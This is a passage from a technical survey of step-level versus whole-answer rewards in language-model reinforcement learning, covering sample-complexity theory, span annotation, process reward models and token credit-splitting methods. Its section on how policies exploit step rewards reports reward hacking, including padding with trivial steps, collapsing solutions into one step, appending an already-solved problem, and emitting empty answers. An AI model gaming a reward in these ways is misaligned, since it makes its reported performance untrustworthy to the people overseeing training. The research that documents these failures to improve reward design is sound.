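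A gap of "polynomial factors" can still be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows how large for sequences of H steps with step rewards between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the best policy's total reward, a learner with step rewards needs on the order of H³/ε² sequences, while one with noisy totals needs H⁴/ε². No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H. At 100 steps, that means roughly 100 times as many sequences, and at the 10,000 tokens of an Olmo 3 reasoning answer, 10,000 times as many if every token counts as a step. The hard case in the proof is much like the example with 100 choices, with two options at every step and no uncertainty about where each one leads. Learning from comparisons between pairs of sequences, as in RLHF, adds no further factor of H, but it adds constants that depend on the preference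 model.

Coverage is a bigger problem for text. As Jia and colleagues note, when each action is a token and the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the entire answer. The single-step ratio is then the ratio for whole answers, which can be enormous. If a new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely, and C is at least that large. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little with a dataset of realistic size.

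The theorem also concerns what a suitable algorithm could learn from a fixed dataset. GRPO, for example, does not fit step rewards to the totals. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards work better in practice, the likely cause is a limitation of the algorithms. Step rewards could still help someone who has to train a model with those algorithms.

### When step labels need far fewer answers

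Other results from 2026 favour step labels. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), proves that for a chain of n reasoning steps, step labels can reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor on the order of n / log n. Ignoring constants, that is 6.7 times fewer examples at 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer at 100. This is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows a polynomial factor, because n / log n grows more slowly than n.

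Ren and Xie also found an exponential gap between learning from one score per answer and learning from exact labels for each step. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and succeeds only if every step is right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million answers. Until then, every score is 0 and gives almost no information about which options are right. Ren and Xie proved that, with H steps, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least 2^(H−2) answers in the worst case, or about 262,000 for 20 steps. With exact labels for each step, a single answer would be enough, because if the chosen option is labeled wrong, the other must be right.

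This problem doesn't contradict the theorem, even though C is only 2. The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, and here the outcome is their product, so one failed step makes it 0. The outcome can be rewritten as a sum by assigning the whole reward to the last step, but the state at that step must then record whether all the earlier steps were right. The random policy almost never gets every earlier step right, so C rises to about a million, and the theorem no longer guarantees efficient learning.

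*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about long reasoning chains, again in a setting where coverage worsens exponentially with length. When later steps blur the difference between a good and a bad early step, the information the final outcome carries about the early step shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. A critic may then predict nearly the same score after every opening, and Emadi argues that this can be the best prediction the data allow. Sampling more answers to the same prompt has limited benefit because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of answers provides at most as much information as 10 independent ones.

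Learning from outcome rewards can take many more samples than learning from step rewards, even when the problem is short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own data. They proved that outcome rewards are enough when a suitable coverage condition holds, but they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, it grows only as d².

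The number of answers a pretrained model must sample to get a correct one grows exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on how often it already gets each step right. A policy that gets each of 20 steps right half the time succeeds about once in a million answers, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of them. All-or-nothing success also describes proofs better than most answers in RLHF. A helpful reply with one clumsy sentence can still score well, so its score is closer to a sum over its parts than to a product.

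### Whole-answer methods in practice

Simple methods that treat the whole answer as one action have done well in RLHF. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of the reasons behind PPO's design matter less in RLHF than in other kinds of reinforcement learning. In their experiments, REINFORCE-style methods, the family that includes RLOO, outperformed PPO as well as DPO and RAFT, which avoid reinforcement learning. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, which should have given it the lead if noise from the other tokens were the main obstacle. But those estimates come from a learned critic, whose errors may explain the result, so accurate token rewards might still have helped.

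Singh and colleagues tested dense rewards more directly, in 1,668 training runs on six small models. For their main dense reward, they cut each solution to a math problem into six segments. At each of the five cuts, the policy wrote four continuations, and the share that ended in a correct answer was the estimated value at that point. Each segment's reward was the change in estimated value from its start to its end.

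After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this dense reward than with ordinary GRPO, so the finer reward did improve learning from each update. However, the continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates and the dense method only 50.

Singh and colleagues also tried fewer continuations, as well as a cheap critic that predicted values without any. One version of the critic used the change in predicted value across a segment, like PPO with λ at 0. The other subtracted the prediction from the final reward, like λ at 1. The table shows the difference in accuracy from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points:

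| Dense method | Same number of tokens | Same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, reward minus prediction | +0.7 | −0.7 |

In these runs, generating more answers was a better use of computation than giving more detailed feedback on each one. In a separate experiment, the dense reward's updates agreed closely in direction with an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. The agreement remained high when the dense reward had five times its standard weight, but accuracy ended 12.4 points below ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates.

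These models had at most 4 billion parameters and wrote solutions of no more than 768 tokens to problems whose answers software can check. Dense rewards may help more when answers are longer, because a single score then covers more decisions, or when each answer takes a lot of time or computation to produce or score. An earlier method, VinePPO, also estimates values from continuations, using nine at every reasoning step. According to Singh and colleagues, it outperformed GRPO and RLOO and matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Their own adaptation of it used a different training recipe and finished 1.1 points behind ordinary GRPO in the same training time.

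## Labelling the parts of an answer

Sampling continuations can show which parts of an answer are good, but it takes a lot of compute. A more direct way is to have people or another language model label the parts, and then train a reward model on the labels. Labelling may cost too much, though, and annotators may disagree. There may also be no definite answer to whether a part is good, in which case spending more or finding better annotators won't help.

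There is usually a definite answer to whether a sentence contradicts a given encyclopedia article, but not to how much each phrase contributed to a person's preference, because many ways of dividing a score among the tokens fit the same preferences. Some questions need a missing detail before they have a definite answer. For example, whether an unfinished solution will reach the right answer depends on who finishes it.

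Annotators can seem to disagree more than they do, because those who find the same error may mark different words. Suppose three annotators find the error in the answer that called Canberra the country's largest city. One marks "largest", another marks "the country's largest city", and the third marks the whole sentence. A reward for each token would depend on whose labels were used, but a reward for the whole sentence would be the same for all three.

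### Errors marked by people

An early test of such labels came from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. A small language model answered questions using passages from Wikipedia, and paid workers marked its errors. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error, with rewards at different densities:

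| Type of error | Text that gets one reward | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Each reward goes to the last token of its stretch of text. In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly explains that it boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the false claim. The second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for being correct, and the answer gets another +0.3 for being complete. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single reward of −0.35.

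The researchers then compared PPO with these rewards to PPO with an ordinary reward model. On 200 test questions, people preferred the policy trained on marked errors 61 times and the other policy 49 times, with 90 ties. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The result was clearer for missing information, where the policy trained on marked errors won 39 times and lost 19. It also made fewer factual errors.

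Part of this advantage may come from asking narrower questions rather than from locating errors. The reward model for missing information picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the ordinary reward model predicted people's overall preference in only 57.2%. The narrow rewards also had to counterbalance one another. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and contained large amounts of text copied from the passages.

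A second experiment had only one type of error, toxic language, so it came closer to isolating the effect of the reward's location. After each sentence, the policy received a reward equal to the fall in the text's toxicity score. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to a single score for the finished text, so they work like potential-based shaping. The highest toxicity among four texts sampled per prompt averaged 0.081 with a reward for each sentence, 0.130 with one reward for the whole text and 0.192 without training. However, each method had its own tuned settings, including a KL penalty three times as strong for the single reward, so the reward's location may not explain the whole gap.

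Workers took about six minutes per question to give either kind of label, and Wu and colleagues conclude that marking errors takes no longer than comparing answers. But in that time, a worker marking errors labelled and corrected one answer, while a worker giving preferences read four answers and compared all six pairs. Marking errors therefore took about four times as long per answer, though six minutes is still less than the roughly 15 minutes people needed to write a good answer themselves.

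### Agreement on exact spans

The workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues gave rewards to sentences and parts of sentences. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (December 2025) gave annotators even more freedom in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Annotators highlighted anything they liked or disliked in two answers, ticked their reasons on a list, and chose the better answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers in response to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. On average, annotators marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

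Four annotators labelled the same 100 items. Their agreement on which answer was better was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the exact spans and the reasons was negligible.

Correcting the other figures for chance in the same way makes them roughly comparable. If two people would agree on half of all comparisons by chance, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors becomes (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. In the study by Wu and colleagues, three quarters of the answers lacked some information, so two workers guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The workers' actual 85% agreement then becomes 0.60. People agreed somewhat more on a specific question about a fixed piece of text than on overall quality, and hardly at all when they had to choose the piece of text themselves.

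CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators did not necessarily contradict one another. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so they may have left out spans they would have accepted if someone else had pointed them out. On this view, the variation reflects the range of people's preferences and is useful information. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the spans risky to use directly as token rewards. An unmarked word might be good, bad or overlooked, and a reward of zero would treat all three the same.

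The researchers avoided this problem by not assigning numbers to the spans. Llama rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each version formed a preference pair with the next. The two versions in a pair share most of their words, so training focuses on the changed passage.

In human comparisons, the model trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary choices between two answers. On the standard Elo scale, this means people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 4 to 247 points. A model trained only on the first and last versions scored 1612, which was not significantly worse, so most of the benefit may have come from the better rewritten answer rather than from isolating each change.

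Marking spans added little time. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark spans in both answers and choose between them, and 419 seconds to choose without marking. Long answers to hard questions take careful reading either way. For text of this kind, getting annotators to agree on exactly where a fault lies is a bigger problem than the time needed to mark it.

### Labels written by a language model

Language models can mark spans for far less money. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reason about an answer, write a critique and then list the good and poor spans. This cost between $0.0016 and $0.0036 per answer, while Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per question. Wang, Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller reward model to produce the same kind of critique and spans. During reinforcement learning, each token received +1 if it was in a good span, −1 if it was in a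 poor span, and 0 otherwise.

To check the reward model, three annotators per dataset judged whether its spans were correct and whether the critique justified them. The annotators endorsed the spans in 94% of cases for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended questions.

The reward model nevertheless often marked different words from GPT-4o, which had supplied its training labels. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as negative, and the reward model marked only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. This supports CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation, because people seem to accept many different selections as reasonable. It also means that endorsement is an easier test than independent agreement, since annotators first see the proposed spans and the argument for them.

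The labels improved training when they were selective. On four sets of programming problems, the policy trained with them solved 66.1% on average, compared with 62.5% for PPO with a single score. When GPT-4o marked spans without reasoning first, the average fell to 59.2%, lower than for PPO with a single score.

For summaries, the researchers measured overlap with a human-written reference. Spans from human feedback did almost as well as GPT-4o's spans (0.286 and 0.291), and both beat a single score (0.262). Labelling about 70% of the tokens instead of 30% reduced the overlap to 0.196. Many of the additional labels fell on function words such as "the", which are hard to judge as good or bad in a summary.

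Giving each token in a span the same reward also makes longer spans count for more. Good spans in the summaries averaged 8.6 tokens, so a typical one earned 8.6 points, while a wrong name might subtract only one or two. Unlike potential-based shaping, this rule can change which answer has the highest total.

### Process reward models

Solutions to math problems divide into steps more naturally than most answers do, and each step is usually either right or wrong. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. The best-known comparison of the two is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023).

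A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. They stopped at the first negative step. This limited their work, because anyone judging a solution without a known final answer has to look for its first mistake anyway. It also meant they didn't have to decide whether a step is correct if it follows logically from an earlier mistake.

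Even in math, the researchers could not assume that people would agree with their labels, so labellers had to match at least 75% of them on 30 test items before starting on the main dataset. To make the most of the labellers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current process reward model scored highly. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

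The process reward model learned to predict these labels. Its score for a solution was the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If one of them falls to 10%, the score drops to 8%.

When the process reward model chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right final answer. On newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, 72.9% of its choices were right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

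These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using their large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Step labels led to better choices than outcome labels at every dataset size. An earlier study of grade-school math had found similar final accuracy with both kinds of label, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study's smaller amount of step data.

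The reward model still missed some mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. When Bob picks, two of the six balls in his bag are the colour Alice moved. The reward model accepted a solution that counted only one of them and so gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

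Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy. A policy trained on such scores can learn to make more of the mistakes that the reward model misses.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the common approach. A language model, called the completer, finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of these attempts that reach the right answer. Singh and colleagues estimated values for their dense reward in a similar way.

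This requires known answers and a lot of computation. A solution with 32 steps needs 256 continuations, at eight per step. A method called OmegaPRM uses fewer by searching for the first mistake. It tests a step in the middle, then repeats the process in the half that should contain the mistake, so it needs only about five tests, or 40 continuations.

The label measures how likely the completer is to succeed from that point, and it can be a very inaccurate measure of whether the step is correct.

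Suppose the problem asks for the last digit of 17 × 6 + 9. The solution begins by claiming that 17 × 6 is 112, although it is 102. The completer then writes eight continuations:

- Six carry on with 112, get 121 and answer 1.
- One notices the mistake, gets 111 and answers 1.
- One makes another mistake, gets 120 and answers 0.

The right answer is 1, and seven of the eight continuations reach it, so the wrong step gets a label of 0.875. If the problem had asked for the full value of 17 × 6 + 9, only one of the same eight continuations would have reached the right answer, 111, and the label would have been 0.125, even though the step is equally wrong in both problems.

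Many datasets turn these shares into yes-or-no labels. One common rule labels a step correct if any continuation succeeds, so the wrong step 17 × 6 = 112 would be labelled correct both times. On hard problems, a correct step can be labelled incorrect because the completer cannot solve the rest.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, compares these labels with two alternatives. In the main test, a model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. The error-finding score below is the F1 score, which is high only if a model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. The last column shows how often the solution that the reward model scored highest out of eight had the right final answer.

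| Source of step labels | Training samples | Error-finding score | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so only the labels differ. On grade-school problems, the reward model trained on continuations was the best at finding errors, scoring 74.0 against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On the hardest set, it scored 19.8 against the other model's 44.3. It recognized only 54.4% of the correct solutions there, against 86.3%, as one would expect if the completer often failed after correct steps.

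Choosing among eight solutions reversed the ranking. The differences are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. But Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect a reversal. Policies often reach right answers through faulty steps, and a reward model that detects the faults will reject some solutions that count as right on the test. A reward model trained on PRM800K detected the error in 38.2% of solutions with right answers but faulty steps, compared with 3.8% for one trained on an older public set of continuation labels.

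The researchers got better labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

After this filtering, yes-or-no labels worked much better than shares. Zhang and colleagues argue that a correct step should not get a lower label merely because the rest of the problem is hard. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead trains on the shares directly, so that uncertain estimates affect the reward model less. The choice of label depends on whether the reward model should judge correctness or predict success.

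Repeated checking can remove the need for known answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check each solution 16 times and labelled each step by majority vote. When the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's results, their labels matched the majority vote on 89% of the steps and a single check on 76%.

A reward model trained on the votes had an error-finding score of 67.5. When the checker ran only once but was given the right answer, the score was 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answer biased the checker, which then accepted faulty steps in solutions with the right answer and rejected sound steps in solutions with a wrong one.

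### How policies exploit step rewards

A process reward model that is good at choosing solutions may still be a poor training target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The policy can also increase its reward by changing how many steps it writes, even if the model scores each step correctly.

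This depends on how training combines the scores. In an invented example, each ordinary step scores 0.9, a wrong step 0.1, and a trivial step, such as restating the problem, 0.99.

| Solution | Sum | Product | Average | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary steps | 2.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same with five trivial steps | 7.65 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| The same three steps written as one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
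| Two ordinary steps, one wrong and five trivial | 6.85 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

Summing the step scores lets trivial steps more than make up for a mistake. Averaging them also rewards padding, though less strongly. Multiplying them favours answers with fewer steps, even if the reasoning is the same.

Rahman and colleagues observed policies exploiting both directions. One of their rewards gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If three of a solution's four steps are correct, adding six trivial correct steps raises the share from 75% to 90% and the reward by 0.06, without fixing the mistake.

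Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. The policy then put the entire solution into one step, which could earn the full reward instead of a fraction of it.

The policy also learned to follow its answer to the actual problem with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model graded the appended solution instead and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with no text after it.

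### Scoring a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the trouble to adding up step rewards, which lets good steps make up for earlier bad ones. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a bias built into the usual method. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the score of the worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, and the steps after it get 0.

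For example, suppose the third of four steps is wrong:

| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| 2, correct | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| 3, wrong | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4, scored as correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives the wrong step a positive return because a high score follows it, while the new rule gives it a negative return. The two correct steps before it get the same negative return, but they will get higher returns in other solutions where no mistake follows.

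In the experiments, summed rewards ruined training after about 25 updates. The process reward model gave high scores to general remarks about how to approach a problem and lower scores to attempts to solve it, many of which contained errors. The policy learned to make such remarks and leave out the solution.

With worst-step scoring, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five sets of math problems, up from 39.5% before training. Training with automatic answer checks instead of step scores gave 48.3%. On one of the test sets, training with the process reward model reached the same accuracy as training with answer checks in about 30% as many updates.

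These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training. After about 270 updates, the policy trained only on step scores began to produce empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday". The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these fragments high scores even though nothing followed them. Using the score of the worst step doesn't prevent this, because the only step has a high score. The same failure appeared in every run that relied only on the process reward model.

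Adding answer checks for 10% of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of this improvement came from one test set. On the other four, step scores, answer checks and the mixture all averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The mixture also led by 2 to 3 points on two other models, so it probably helped, but its stability is a stronger reason to use it than its top score.

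Worst-step scoring also makes a solution's score depend on a single judgment. If a reward model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, a flawless 30-step solution has a 45% chance of having at least one step rejected. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used step scores to select solutions for training and got better results from the average than from the worst step or the sum. The policy received no direct reward for its step scores, so training did less to encourage padding, and resistance to occasional scoring errors probably mattered more.

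### DeepSeek-R1 and later attempts

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a process reward model, which is a model trained to score the steps of an answer. Its 2025 report on R1 lists such models among its unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. It also expected a process reward model to lead to reward hacking, and retraining that model would have complicated training and required more resources. DeepSeek did consider these models useful for ranking finished answers.

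Later work has made more progress on judging steps than on defining them. Rahman and colleagues first trained their policy to put each step between special tags, which works for math because solutions already have a suitable structure. Wang and colleagues left step rewards out of their experiments on open-ended questions because the answers had no clear reasoning steps. For code, GPT-4o could divide programs into blocks, but PPO with step rewards solved 60.3% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 62.5% it solved with a single score.

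Judging steps has become easier because language models can now check a solution many times and explain their reasoning. Rahman and colleagues trained a reward model to explain its judgment of every step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. A policy trained on its verdicts solved 47.4% of problems across six math test sets, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on known answers. Checking the steps improved the reward model, but the policy still received only one reward per answer, based on the final verdict.

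The researchers also used the step labels in the policy's updates. When the verdict was favourable, they gave no credit to steps labelled as wrong, and when it was unfavourable, they did not penalize steps labelled as correct. This raised average accuracy on three of the test sets from 41.1% to 44.0%. Without a penalty for extra steps, however, the policy again split its solutions into too many steps. The reward model then found few errors in the long solutions, and the step labels had almost no effect.

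## Splitting a whole-answer score among tokens

A reward model processes every token of an answer before it produces a score, so its computations may contain information about which tokens affected the score. Several methods use this information to divide the score among the tokens, without new labels from people or other models. Most keep the total unchanged and use potential-based shaping, aiming to speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal.

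### Three ways to divide the same score

A reward model computes an output at every token, although normally only the last one serves as the score. Engineers can also take a reading partway through an answer and treat it as a score for the text so far. Suppose an answer about Australia's capital has four parts and a score of 0.6, and the reading before the answer starts is 0. The table divides the score in two ways, with invented numbers:

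| Part of the answer | Reading after it | Difference | Attention weight | Share by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is" | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "Canberra," | 0.9 | +0.7 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| "the country's largest city" | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| "and the seat of parliament." | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

In RED, Li and colleagues give each token the reading after it minus the reading before it, so the correct name gets 0.7 and the false claim gets -0.6. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the reading before the answer, which is rarely 0 in practice. Subtracting that first reading doesn't change which answer scores best, because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

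*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses attention weights to split the score instead. A language model computes each output partly by mixing information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes. They are never negative and add up to 1. The method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the weights that the reward model's last layer uses at the final token, averages them for each token of the answer, and gives the token that share of the score.

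ABC cannot mark one part of a good answer as harmful, because a large attention weight shows that the model drew heavily on a token but not whether the token raised or lowered the score. In the example, the false claim receives 0.18, more than the correct name. If the whole answer had scored −0.6, the correct name would have been penalized. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, turn to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The rule adds the members one at a time, notes how much each one changes the total, and averages the changes over every possible order. Suppose part A of an answer scores 0.5 alone, part B scores 0.1 alone, and together they score 0.4:

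| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| B, then A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 |

RED would use only the order in the text, which gives 0.5 and −0.1. The Shapley value also splits the credit for combinations evenly. If "banker" and "interest" add nothing to a joke's score separately but 0.8 together, each gets 0.4. Unlike an advantage, this credit doesn't depend on how often the policy already chooses those words, so it is better for explaining a score than for showing what the policy still has to learn.

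Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of parts. An answer with 20 parts needs more than a million scores. SCAR therefore often groups tokens into phrases or sentences, and uses an approximation in which the number of scores grows only with the square of the number of parts.

To score a combination, SCAR replaces each missing part with blanks. The result can be text that nobody would write, or text with a different meaning. For example, "Never mix bleach with ammonia" becomes dangerous advice without its first word. The credits depend on how the reward model scores such fragments, although it was trained only on complete answers.

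### Credits that depend on later words

Chan and colleagues prove that ABC is a form of potential-based shaping, and Cao and colleagues state a similar theorem for SCAR. The potential in the ABC proof is the final score multiplied by the attention weights of the tokens so far. The score and the weights both depend on the finished answer, so the potential is a function of the partial text only if that text determines the rest. This is true when the policy always chooses its most likely token, but not during training, when it samples tokens.

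The difference matters because PPO evaluates a token using the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the policy generates another ending for the Canberra answer, which lowers the total score from 0.60 to 0.55 but receives half of the attention. The new ending gets a reward of 0.275, while the better ending got 0.24. The earlier parts get less reward, but PPO ignores their rewards when it evaluates the ending, so the update favours the worse answer.

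Chan and colleagues often mix the shared-out reward with the original end-of-answer reward. With equal weights, the better ending would earn 0.42 and the worse one 0.41, so mixing can correct the ranking. RED avoids the problem because each reading depends only on the text up to that point.

### How much the division itself matters

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a uniform split, which gives every token an equal share. A uniform split contains no information about which tokens were good. The table shows the average reward during training, on a different scale for each task:

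| Task | Policy | One score | Uniform split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For film reviews, attention clearly helped, and ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, the uniform split provided 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain. A language model judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time, but this comparison did not include the uniform split.

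Spreading the score across tokens can help because PPO's advantage estimate gives less weight to later rewards. With λ at 0.95, and ignoring the critic's predictions, the first token of a 200-token answer receives 0.00004 of a score that arrives at the end. If the score is spread evenly, the token receives 0.1 of it. An accurate critic would make up the difference, but early in training the critic is often inaccurate.

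Chan and colleagues' tests with longer film reviews fit this explanation. As they raised the required length from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, some runs with a single score failed, while runs with every kind of dense reward, including the uniform split, remained stable. They did not search extensively for better settings, so ordinary PPO might also have been stable with some tuning.

The uniform split did less well when Cao and colleagues repeated the dialogue task with the same 7-billion-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter reward model. After training, it scored a reward of 6.17 on test prompts, compared with 6.93 for ordinary PPO. The uniform split may speed up early learning but still lead to a worse policy.

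SCAR reached 7.31 on that task. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its answers beat ordinary PPO's in 56.3% of comparisons and ABC's in 54.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy, SCAR beat ordinary PPO in 61.2% of comparisons and ABC in 60.3%. The token-level version raised the reward less than ABC did in the same computing time because it had to score so many combinations. SCAR came out ahead of the other methods when it split the score among phrases instead, although that comparison used one run of each method.

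Li and colleagues tested RED on three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the supervised model it had started from. The table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points:

| Policy | Questions, PPO | Questions, PPO with RED | Summaries, PPO | Summaries, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +2.0 | +39.0 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
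| LLaMA3-8B | +12.5 | +13.0 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.5 | +5.0 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED raised the reward model's average score in all six cases, but GPT-4's judgments showed a clear benefit in only three. With LLaMA3-8B, RED had both more wins and more losses than PPO in the question comparisons. On questions, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO with both policies that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute this to attention weights being a poor measure of how much credit each token deserves.

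Another experiment suggests that a split can help even if it is inaccurate. Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards, about as large as the usual variation among the rewards in an answer, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. The policy still scored higher than one trained with a single reward at the end. A good result for a splitting method therefore doesn't prove that the method found the right tokens.

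### Splitting by sentences and steps

If token credits are noisy, it may be safer to assign credit to larger units of text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that people mostly judge claims and sentences, and that reward models predict those judgments imperfectly, so splitting the score more finely can attach the reward model's errors to individual words and make training unstable.

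The method splits the score first among sentences, then among tokens. It creates up to three variants of each sentence by deleting one word at a time. It estimates the sentence's influence from how each deletion changes the score and the numbers that represent the sentence's meaning. A bargaining formula converts these estimates into positive shares and strongly disfavours any division that leaves a sentence with almost nothing. A small network, trained along with the policy, then distributes each sentence's share among its tokens.

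In PPO, these shares only adjust the strength of the update. The method multiplies the whole answer's advantage by a bounded, nonnegative factor for each token. If the answer about Canberra has a positive advantage, training still makes the false claim more likely, though perhaps by a smaller amount than the correct name. Like ABC, the method cannot penalize one part of an answer and reward another.

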